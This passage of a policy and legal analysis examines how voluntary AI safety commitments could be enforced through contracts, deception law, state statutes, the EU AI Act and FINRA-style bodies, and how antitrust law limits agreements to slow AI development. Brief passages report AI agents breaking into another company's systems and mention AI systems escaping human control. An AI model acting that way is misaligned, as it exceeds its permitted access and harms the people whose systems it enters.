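Even the effective penalties were slow. The NRC closed Peach Bottom 27 months after INPO's inspectors first reported a decline, and Google cited six years of failures when it rejected Entrust. Late enforcement can still help with a dangerous plant or a careless certificate issuer, because the danger continues until someone deals with it. But an AI developer that skipped two weeks of testing would have released its model long before any of these procedures finished.

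These famous cases are not a random sample of industry bodies. People write about a body when a plant closes, a building collapses or a scandal breaks, and much less when its members quietly follow or ignore its rules, so the cases cannot show how often voluntary discipline works. Some of the evidence also comes from the enforcers, as when Pate recounted his own institute's warnings and Google justified its own decisions. Because the industries differed in their laws, competition and risks, the cases suggest reasons why a rule held or failed without proving which mattered most.

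## How a voluntary rule becomes legally enforceable

An industry body that controls nothing its members need may still be able to rely on the law. Members can turn its rules into a contract. A public agency can act against a firm that claims to follow a rule but doesn't. A statute can require firms to follow their own published policies. A legislature can also give the body itself legal power over an industry. These routes are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

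### Membership as a contract

A firm that joins an association normally agrees to its rules, and British and American courts generally treat that agreement as a contract. The contract can allow the association to demand records, send inspectors, impose fines, and suspend or expel members. It does not bind firms that never joined, and members of the public usually cannot sue over a broken rule because they are not parties to the contract.

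The English Court of Appeal limited trade associations' power to discipline members in *Lee v Showmen's Guild of Great Britain* (1952). The Guild, a trade association of fairground operators, banned unfair competition between members. When two members claimed the same pitch at a fair, a committee decided that one of them, Frank Lee, had competed unfairly. It fined him £100 and treated him as expelled when he did not pay. The court held that Lee's conduct could not count as unfair competition under the rule, so the fine and the expulsion were void. Lord Justice Denning said that the committee's authority came only from the members' contract, and that the members could not make the committee the final judge of what the contract meant.

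Courts are reluctant to reconsider the facts of a disciplinary case. They mainly ask whether the association followed its own rules, gave the member a fair hearing and acted in good faith. Under California's Corporations Code, a non-profit such as a trade association has followed a fair procedure if it gives the member 15 days' notice of a suspension or expulsion, with reasons, and hears the member's answer at least five days before the penalty takes effect. If an AI forum required a two-week test before launch, a developer that cut the test short could release its model before the notice period ended. An expelled firm may also have a claim under competition law.

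The same code lets a member resign at any time. The member still owes its unpaid dues and anything else it had already agreed to pay, but the association's rules normally stop applying to what it does after resigning. Members can commit themselves for longer by signing a separate contract for a fixed term, as the clothing brands in the Bangladesh Accord did for five years.

Even while a contract is in force, an association may struggle to get a useful remedy. Courts usually award damages for what the other side lost, and an association loses little money when a member launches a model early. The contract could set a fine, but a court may refuse to enforce one that is out of proportion to the likely harm. A court could also order the member to wait if the association found out before the launch.

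### Public promises and deception law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a firm that misleads the public even if the firm has no contract with anyone. Section 5(a) of the FTC Act bans deceptive or unfair practices in commerce, as Legal 500's *FTC Staff Send Warning Letters To 25 Healthcare Plan Marketers* (2026) notes. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who interpret it reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, and it presumes that explicit claims are material.

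The FTC applied this power to an industry code in 2012. Google belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, a self-regulatory body whose code required members to disclose how they collected data. The FTC alleged that Google told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would prevent ad tracking, then tracked them anyway. It also charged Google with misrepresenting its compliance with the code. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting liability.

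The FTC could seek that penalty because Google was already under an order from an earlier case not to misrepresent its privacy practices. A company that deceives customers for the first time usually gets only an order to stop, and pays a penalty if it breaks the order. The first broken promise may therefore lead to little more than legal fees and bad publicity.

A specific claim is easier to enforce than a vague one. If a developer's website says that it tests every new model for two weeks before release, but it releases one after five days of testing, the claim is false, and a bank that chose the model because of it has good reason to feel misled. If the website says only that the developer "takes testing seriously", the FTC would find it hard to prove the statement false, however little testing the developer did.

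A promise about future conduct is also harder to challenge than a statement of fact, because the developer may have meant it at the time. If the developer publicly drops the promise before its next launch, it is no longer misleading anyone. It might also argue that a pledge about biological weapons never affected what its customers bought, although the FTC's presumption that explicit claims matter to customers would help the agency.

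The promises made by the six companies that signed the White House accord included "robust internal controls" and an external auditor. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that because the promises are public, the FTC could punish a company that breaks them. This is convincing for a promise that is easy to check. A company that said it had appointed an auditor when it had not would be making a false statement. The argument is less convincing for the internal controls, and the Cato Institute itself asks who would decide whether they are "robust". It also asks what would happen if a new developer had not signed. Deception law does not cover that case, because the developer would have made no promise to break.

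The FTC's current investigation of AI developers does not test this argument. The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the accord. But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had begun it before OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. When Keith (2026) reported the confirmation in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

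On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal document demands, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The marketing material would be central to a deception case, which depends on what a company told its customers. Such demands come before any lawsuit, and the FTC may never file one.

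States have similar laws and have moved faster. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, each in their own state's courts. They allege that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). California sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

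No court has ruled on these claims, which concern OpenAI's own conduct and assurances more than any promise it shared with rivals. A ruling may still show how specific a safety assurance must be before a court will call it false.

### State laws on published policies

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, lets the state enforce an AI developer's published safety framework without proving that a customer was misled. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside testers, and take account of national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a developer breaks its framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, the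 state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

An association's rule can become legally enforceable without any change to the association. If a member copies a rule requiring two weeks of testing into its own framework, California can penalise the member for testing for only five days. Resigning from the association would not prevent the penalty, because the rule would still be in the member's framework.

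But the developer can rewrite the framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but does not require advance notice. A developer could shorten the testing period in its framework, launch the model and explain the change a few weeks later. Competitors and journalists would notice, which might embarrass the developer, but it would not have broken its framework.

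The penalty is also small. The smallest company these duties cover has annual revenue of $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue. A court might count several violations in one launch, and the publicity might cost more than the fine. But the fine alone would do little to deter a larger developer that expected to gain nine days of sales.

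An early dispute shows how a developer can benefit from writing the rule itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cyberattacks. The group said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting outside human control, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but it would have been harder for the company to rely on its own intent if an outside body had written the rule.

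New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days for most incidents.

SB 315 in Illinois adds outside audits to this approach. An auditor can find out what a developer did before a launch. Otherwise, the attorney general learns this mainly from the developer or whistleblowers. But auditing cannot make a lax framework strict, and outside certification of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents.

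### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, whether or not it has signed anything. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties are broad, so the Act provides for a code of practice that spells out how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with developers and others, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

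Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can use the code to show that it meets its duties, and the Commission mainly checks whether it follows the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other adequate means that it meets the same duties. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. However, signing gives a company no immunity, and following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for formal European standards.

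Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both remain subject to the Act. A signatory that withdrew would, like Meta, still be subject to it, so leaving is much less attractive than resigning from a trade association.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of turnover is about eleven days' revenue, so the maximum fine could outweigh the profit from launching nine days early if the Commission was likely to detect the breach. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which a fine under SB 53 does not require.

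The code's weak point is that developers still make many of the important judgments. Under its release commitment, signatories promise not to go ahead with a model unless they find its systemic risks acceptable. But each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it has to justify to the Commission. How strict the commitment is will depend on how willing the Commission's staff are to reject weak justifications and whether they have the expertise to do so.

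### FINRA and compulsory membership

US federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA. A firm that resigns therefore has to give up that business. FINRA can also bring a case against a firm or an employee for two years after they leave, so they can't avoid a penalty just by resigning.

FINRA can demand documents and testimony from firms and their staff, and it can bar people who refuse. Anyone it bars cannot work for any other member firm. It can also fine, suspend or expel a firm. Most penalties are less severe than a bar or expulsion. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions April 2026* (2026) lists a New York firm, Velocity Capital, that accepted a censure and a $125,000 fine over its supervision of employees' outside business, without admitting or denying the findings.

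The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. It reviews FINRA's rules and can change them. A firm that loses before a FINRA hearing panel can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has spent years challenging this system. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* traces the dispute to a complaint that FINRA filed in 2019. In March 2022 a hearing panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged them unfair prices. It ordered the firm to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution, stop the misconduct and leave the industry. Alpine sued that October. In April 2023 FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel the firm, alleging more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop the misconduct.

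Alpine argued that FINRA was unconstitutional whether it was public or private. In its view, if FINRA is part of the government, the president should appoint its leaders and firms may be entitled to a jury. If it is private, Congress cannot give it government power without enough public supervision. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington accepted part of the second argument. It held that FINRA could not expel Alpine through the faster proceeding until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because an expelled firm could go out of business before the SEC heard its appeal.

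The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025. The same day, FINRA proposed to give firms time to seek SEC review, according to Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025).

In April 2026 District Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of the lawsuit, holding that FINRA is a private body under sufficient SEC supervision. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) explains that the claim about jury trials had to go directly to an appeals court. Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. In March 2025 FINRA's adjudicatory council decided to expel Alpine, which has appealed that decision separately to the SEC.

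FINRA quickly relied on Judge Howell's ruling to refuse another broker a jury, on the ground that the Constitution does not require private membership bodies to hold jury trials before fining members (*Order Denying Respondent's Motion to Dismiss on Constitutional Grounds*, 2026). But a different federal appeals court, while upholding FINRA's authority over a firm's unregistered owner, raised doubts about deciding such cases without a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). In October 2026 a broker asked the Supreme Court to consider FINRA's power to impose fines through its own proceedings (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026).

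Supervision makes FINRA's powers easier to defend in court but slows enforcement. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes a broker, Frank Black, who spent ten years in proceedings before FINRA and the SEC over sanctions of just over $70,000. The group is campaigning against FINRA's powers and may have picked an extreme case. But Alpine's case has also been running since 2019, long enough for AI developers to release and replace several generations of models.

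### What a private copy of FINRA would lack

AI developers could copy FINRA's rulebook, hearing panels and scale of fines into a membership contract. The table shows which of FINRA's powers they could not copy.

| | FINRA | A private body of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | The law requires it | Each developer decides |
| Records and testimony | Firms and staff who refuse risk a bar | Only what members have agreed to provide |
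| Fines | A firm that refuses to pay can lose its right to trade | The body has to sue, or expel the member |
| Expulsion | Ends the firm's business with the public | Ends membership, and the developer can still sell its models |
| Resignation | FINRA can bring a case for two more years | Usually ends the duty, unless a separate contract continues it |
| Supervision | The SEC reviews rules and penalties | Courts review penalties if a member sues |

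A private body would also have less protection from lawsuits by its own members. American courts generally give FINRA immunity from suits for damages over its regulatory decisions, because it does work that the SEC would otherwise have to do. A private association that expelled a large developer would have to defend the decision at its own expense if the developer sued, possibly after losing that developer's dues.

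## Competition law's limits on agreements between rivals

When an association's members compete with each other, its rules are agreements between rivals, and competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) bans many of these. Its main target is the cartel, a group of firms that agree to charge more or produce less. A court could see a promise by several AI developers to hold back new models in much the same way, even if they made it for safety. The more firmly an association controls when its members release products, the greater its legal risk may be.

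### The American and European prohibitions

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A literal reading would cover most contracts. For example, a baker that promises all its bread to one café can't sell it to another. The Supreme Court has therefore interpreted the section as banning only unreasonable restraints, and courts have two main ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

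Under the per se rule, a court treats certain agreements as illegal without asking what effect they had or why the firms made them. Holland & Knight, a law firm that has analysed possible agreements to slow AI development, lists price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output as agreements of this kind. If three bakers agree to bake no more than 500 loaves a day each, a court will not consider evidence that the limit improves public health.

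Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which the Supreme Court set out in three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The firms can then show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. Plaintiffs often fail at the first step, so whether a court applies this rule can determine the outcome.

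Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A firm that delays a product on its own does not violate it, even if its rivals independently do the same. If the firms agreed to the delay, customers who lost money can sue for three times their loss. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, though it generally reserves them for plain cartels.

The European Union's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers agreements between firms, looser coordination between them, and decisions by their associations, so it applies even to rules that a trade association presents as its own. The article's list of banned conduct includes limiting technical development. Some agreements are so likely to harm competition that the European Commission does not have to prove any effect. These restrictions "by object", as lawyers call them, resemble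 the American per se category.

Article 101(3) matters a good deal for safety rules because it lets firms defend even a restriction by object. They must prove that the agreement improves production or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in the market. If the defence fails, the Commission can fine each firm up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

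### Safety as a defence

The leading American case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers competing on price would cut corners and design dangerous buildings.

The trial court made no finding on whether that was true, and the Supreme Court held that none was needed. Judges applying the Sherman Act ask only whether an agreement promotes or restricts competition, because Congress has already decided that competition is good for the public. Justice Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, warned that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

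In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), Justice Stevens left some room for professional rules that help competition to work. An association of AI developers could argue that a common test lets a hospital compare two models before buying one. It would have much more difficulty arguing that its members must all delay new models because competition would otherwise make them careless. The engineers made a similar argument for their ban on competitive bidding, and the Court rejected it.

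A good motive does little to protect an agreement between rivals. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington refused new cases until the city raised their fees, arguing that better pay would mean better defence. The Supreme Court treated the boycott as illegal per se, however worthy its aim.

European courts have been more willing to consider an association's purpose. The Dutch bar prohibited lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice accepted that this restricted competition, because a combined firm might have served some clients better. It still upheld the rule, because the bar could reasonably think it necessary to keep lawyers independent and their clients' secrets safe. Under this reasoning, an association may restrict competition if the restriction is inherent in pursuing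 a legitimate aim and goes no further than the aim requires.

The Dutch bar had statutory powers, which a forum of AI developers would lack. But in *Meca-Medina* (2006), the court applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules written by private bodies in international sport. Two long-distance swimmers who had tested positive for a steroid challenged their suspension. They lost, but the court said an excessive penalty could break competition law.

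*International Skating Union v Commission* (2023) then narrowed the exception. The union could ban speed skaters, in some cases for life, for competing in events it had not authorised. It made money from its own events, so it had a reason to refuse permission to rival organisers. The court held that the *Wouters* reasoning cannot justify a restriction by object, which firms can defend only by meeting the conditions of Article 101(3).

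Under EU law, an agreement between developers to delay releasing AI models might well be a restriction by object, because Article 101 mentions technical development. The developers would then have to prove that customers shared in the benefit and that separate decisions by each company would not have been enough. That is a heavy burden, but they would be allowed to argue that the delay prevented accidents. An American court following National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States might refuse to consider that argument.

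### Excluding firms

An association can punish a member by expelling it, but this may raise an antitrust problem because the other members are jointly refusing to deal with a competitor. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange told its members to cut their direct telephone wires to Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas who was not a member, and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court said this would ordinarily be illegal per se. Federal securities law gave the exchange some freedom to police its members' dealings, but not to cut somebody off without notice or a hearing.

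Twelve years later the court allowed the same exchange to fix its members' commissions, because the Securities and Exchange Commission had power over those rates and actively reviewed them (*Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange*, 1975). FINRA operates under similar supervision, but private associations do not, so they cannot count on the same protection.

The court took a more relaxed view of expulsion in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A cooperative that bought office supplies for about 100 member shops expelled one of them without a hearing. The shop could still buy from the cooperative but lost its share of the profits. The court held that such an expulsion is illegal per se only if the association has market power or exclusive access to something firms need to compete, and that the lack of a hearing did not by itself violate antitrust law.

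On that reasoning, an association takes little legal risk by removing a developer's committee seats, as the British drug industry's association did to Novo Nordisk, but a large developer can do without those seats. The association takes a large legal risk if its members jointly cut the developer off from computing power.

### Captured standards

Members can also misuse an association's technical authority against each other. By the early 1970s, most states had made the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler safety code part of their law. A small company, Hydrolevel, was then selling a new device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the market leader, McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the committee responsible for the part of the code covering such devices. He helped write a question to the society about them, and the committee's chairman sent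 a reply suggesting Hydrolevel's design was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the reply to customers.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable for a letter that volunteers on its code committee had written, which was used to discredit a competitor of one volunteer's employer. The society had neither approved the letter nor gained from it, but the volunteers had appeared to act with its authority. A forum of AI developers would face the same danger if engineers on loan from its largest members wrote its tests.

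In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered a vote by the National Fire Protection Association on whether its electrical code should allow wires to run through plastic tubing instead of the usual steel. Steel companies recruited 230 people, including the wife of one company's sales director, to join the association and attend its annual meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers argued that they were lobbying governments, which often adopted the code, and that American law protects lobbying. The court rejected this defense, but said private standards can be good for competition if experts judge the merits and the procedures stop interested members from biasing the result.

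A voluntary code can also be illegal when no firm or group has taken control of it for its own benefit. American television stations subscribed to a National Association of Broadcasters code that barred advertisements shorter than a minute from promoting two unrelated products. In 1982 a federal judge, Harold Greene, found this rule illegal per se. A company that wanted to advertise two products briefly had to buy more airtime than it needed, which raised demand and therefore prices. Greene left the code's limits on advertising minutes for trial, but the broadcasters settled first and gave up their advertising rules. They soon abolished the whole code, including standards for children's programmes that the judge had not ruled against.

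### Two agreements to hold back cleaner cars

The two closest precedents for an agreement to slow AI come from the car industry. Each concerned technology that a company could have introduced earlier or made better, though the companies also had respectable reasons to cooperate.

In the 1950s scientists traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust. The American carmakers set up a joint research programme through their trade association, and in 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution controls without charging each other. They presented this as a public service, since no company would keep a cure for smog to itself. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the association, alleging that they had used the arrangement to avoid competing over pollution control.

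According to the complaint, the carmakers had agreed to install new equipment only on a common date. They could have fitted a device that burned fumes from the engine's crankcase nationwide on 1962 models, and at least some were willing to, but they allegedly agreed to wait for the 1963 models. The complaint also said that in 1964 they tried to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. California law made such controls compulsory once the state approved at least two devices, and in June 1964 it approved four from companies outside the car industry. The carmakers then found they could fit their own equipment to the 1966 models.

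The case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce. The companies admitted nothing. They had to end the patent-sharing arrangement, license their existing patents free of charge to anyone who asked, and stop agreeing to restrict or delay pollution controls. The decree also limited their exchange of confidential technical information. Because they settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true or whether joint research alone would have been legal.

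Still, the alleged arrangement makes economic sense. A company has little reason to invent anything if it knows it must share every invention and can't install it before its rivals do. Similarly, rivals in Schinkel and Spiegel's model invest less in responsibility when they decide on it together. It took outsiders to upset the plan. If the carmakers' association could have kept those four devices off California's list, buyers might have waited at least another year.

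The European Commission's decision of July 2021 concerned Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche. Their diesel cars injected a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to turn harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue can make the exhaust cleaner, but it requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. From 2009 to 2014 the companies' engineers met regularly and agreed on tank sizes, refill ranges and an estimate of average consumption.

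The European Commission concluded that Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had removed each other's uncertainty about whether any of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, though all three had the technology to do so. It fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. All three acknowledged their part in it. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any agreement on prices or customers.

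The Commission objected to the companies agreeing to limit how much they would reduce pollution, but it did not object to some of the technical cooperation their engineers had discussed. It told them that standardising the AdBlue filler opening, setting quality standards for the liquid and jointly developing software for the dosing system raised no competition concerns.

Unlike the agreements in both cases, an agreement to delay AI models would hold back the product that might cause the harm. The carmakers allegedly delayed equipment that protected the public. This difference gives the developers a better moral case, and perhaps a better legal one in Europe. It may not help them in the United States, because under the engineers' case courts cannot consider whether less competition would make the public safer.

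The car cases also suggest that a minimum standard is legally safer than a uniform one. The companies got into trouble by ensuring that none of them did better than the rest. A rule requiring every developer to run at least a certain test leaves each one free to test more and advertise the fact.

### The request for an antitrust waiver

In June 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and "pace the frontier". He wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits, which might cover computing power, training methods and the use of AI to improve AI. He wrote that some of this would need government support and, acknowledging the antitrust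 problem, asked officials to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as reported in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company did not think it had to wait for an exemption. Three days after the essay, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and that the three did not need a waiver. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he compared the discussions to airlines helping each other on safety.

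Amodei and Lehane may have disagreed less than it seemed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, describes talks between the companies that were apparently about cooperating on safety rather than a wider agreement to slow or halt development. Amodei's proposal included limits on development, which are much riskier under competition law. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

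Current and former officials mostly disliked the idea. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests, which he compared to digging a moat against new competitors. Lina Khan, a former chair, replied that AI had no exemption from existing law. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies did not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law did not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a specific concern. An article on Mondaq, a website that republishes legal analysis, collects these statements.

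None of these officials could have fully protected the developers, because only Congress can grant an exemption from competition law. In guidance, an agency describes how it intends to use its discretion. This may persuade a court, but it cannot stop a customer or a state from suing. The same is true of a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a group of firms whether it currently plans to challenge their proposal.

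Informal encouragement from officials offers even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price argued that officials had known about the scheme and approved it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. By the same reasoning, the White House accord would be a poor defence for an agreement on release dates, even though the president signed it.

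### Guidance and laws already available

Developers have had less official guidance than usual since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, reports that the agencies opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Woodward's division was reported in September to be considering separate guidance on AI safety.

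The old guidelines would not have helped with agreements that are illegal per se. For other agreements, the agencies' policy was not normally to challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than 20 per cent of the market, but few groups of leading AI developers would have been that small.

In a more useful policy statement from 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signatures software uses to recognise an attack, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement did not extend to sharing prices, output or business plans. Woodward mentioned it when discussing AI safety. A report that a certain prompt makes models reveal how to build a weapon resembles this kind of technical information fairly closely, but a discussion of launch dates does not.

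The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives some protection. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and if the participants notify the agencies in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss rather than three times that amount. Congress extended the Act to standards bodies in 2004, but only to those that are open, balance the interests involved and provide for appeals. The protection covers the body but not the companies taking part. A standards body that three developers controlled might not qualify, and even if it did, the developers could still face triple damages.

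Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a further exemption, which would let developers tell each other about AI systems that escape control, biological dangers, cyberattacks, and Chinese firms that try to extract data. Bloomberg reported in September that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. As described, it would not let developers agree to slow development.

### Already lawful, or a shelter for incumbents

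Many antitrust lawyers think AI developers don't need the antitrust waiver they are asking for. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about an exemption in November. Most opposed one, though many wanted guidance, and one suggested that a standards body could deal with safety concerns under existing law. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose its own panel and published the answers without names, so the results are not a representative survey of expert opinion.

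One panel member was uneasy even with the claim that existing law can cope. Allowing harm to competition "to the extent safety requires" would mean weighing safety against competition, which the engineers' case arguably forbids. The expert added that if courts accepted safety as a reason to restrict competition, they might have to accept other social aims too. The expert wanted guidance from the agencies, partly because they can withdraw it when technology changes.

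Critics of safety cooperation worry more about who benefits than about whether it is lawful. The newsletter AI Central points out that a company that helps set the safety threshold for a type of model gains influence over when a competitor's model can reach the market. It also cites Project Glasswing, a consortium that Anthropic formed to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members got exclusive access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic described as far more capable than anything on public sale. A ProMarket analysis cited by the newsletter argued that this arrangement could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. But restricting access is also a sensible way to keep criminals from using a model that is good at finding security flaws, and the critics offer no easy way to distinguish that motive from a desire for commercial advantage.

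The cost of complying with an industry body's rule can be enough to keep small firms out of a market. Suppose a required test costs $2 million per model and a company releases one model a year. The test would cost 0.01 per cent of revenue for a developer with sales of $20 billion, but 10 per cent for a start-up with sales of $20 million. The large developers might sincerely believe in the test and still welcome the burden it puts on smaller rivals. They could more easily answer the suspicion that they want to exclude those rivals if the rule applied only to models above a certain capability, or if they paid for everyone's tests.

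Kanter's and Ferguson's remarks are consistent because they concern different activities. Kanter was defending companies that share what they know about threats. Ferguson was objecting to an exemption combined with regulation, which might protect the companies from both their customers and newcomers. The evidence for cooperation on safety is strongest where the cooperation does not require any developer to release less, release later or offer worse terms. Developers also have the least need for an exemption in those cases.

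### The class action of September 2026

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, and that this reduced the value of the subscriptions. They argue in their complaint that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

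The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

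According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. It is harder to prove that the executives agreed on anything than to prove what each of them said. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to plead facts that suggest an agreement, because firms that behave alike may each have decided separately. Praising an essay falls short of promising a rival to train fewer models. Amodei's remark about needing a waiver could hurt the companies by showing that they knew of the legal risk, or help them by suggesting that the coordination had not yet begun.

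The subscribers would also have to show a loss, which means comparing the service they received with the one they would have received without the alleged agreement. That comparison is difficult when companies have their own safety reasons for pausing. OpenAI, for instance, had already paused some training over the summer after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

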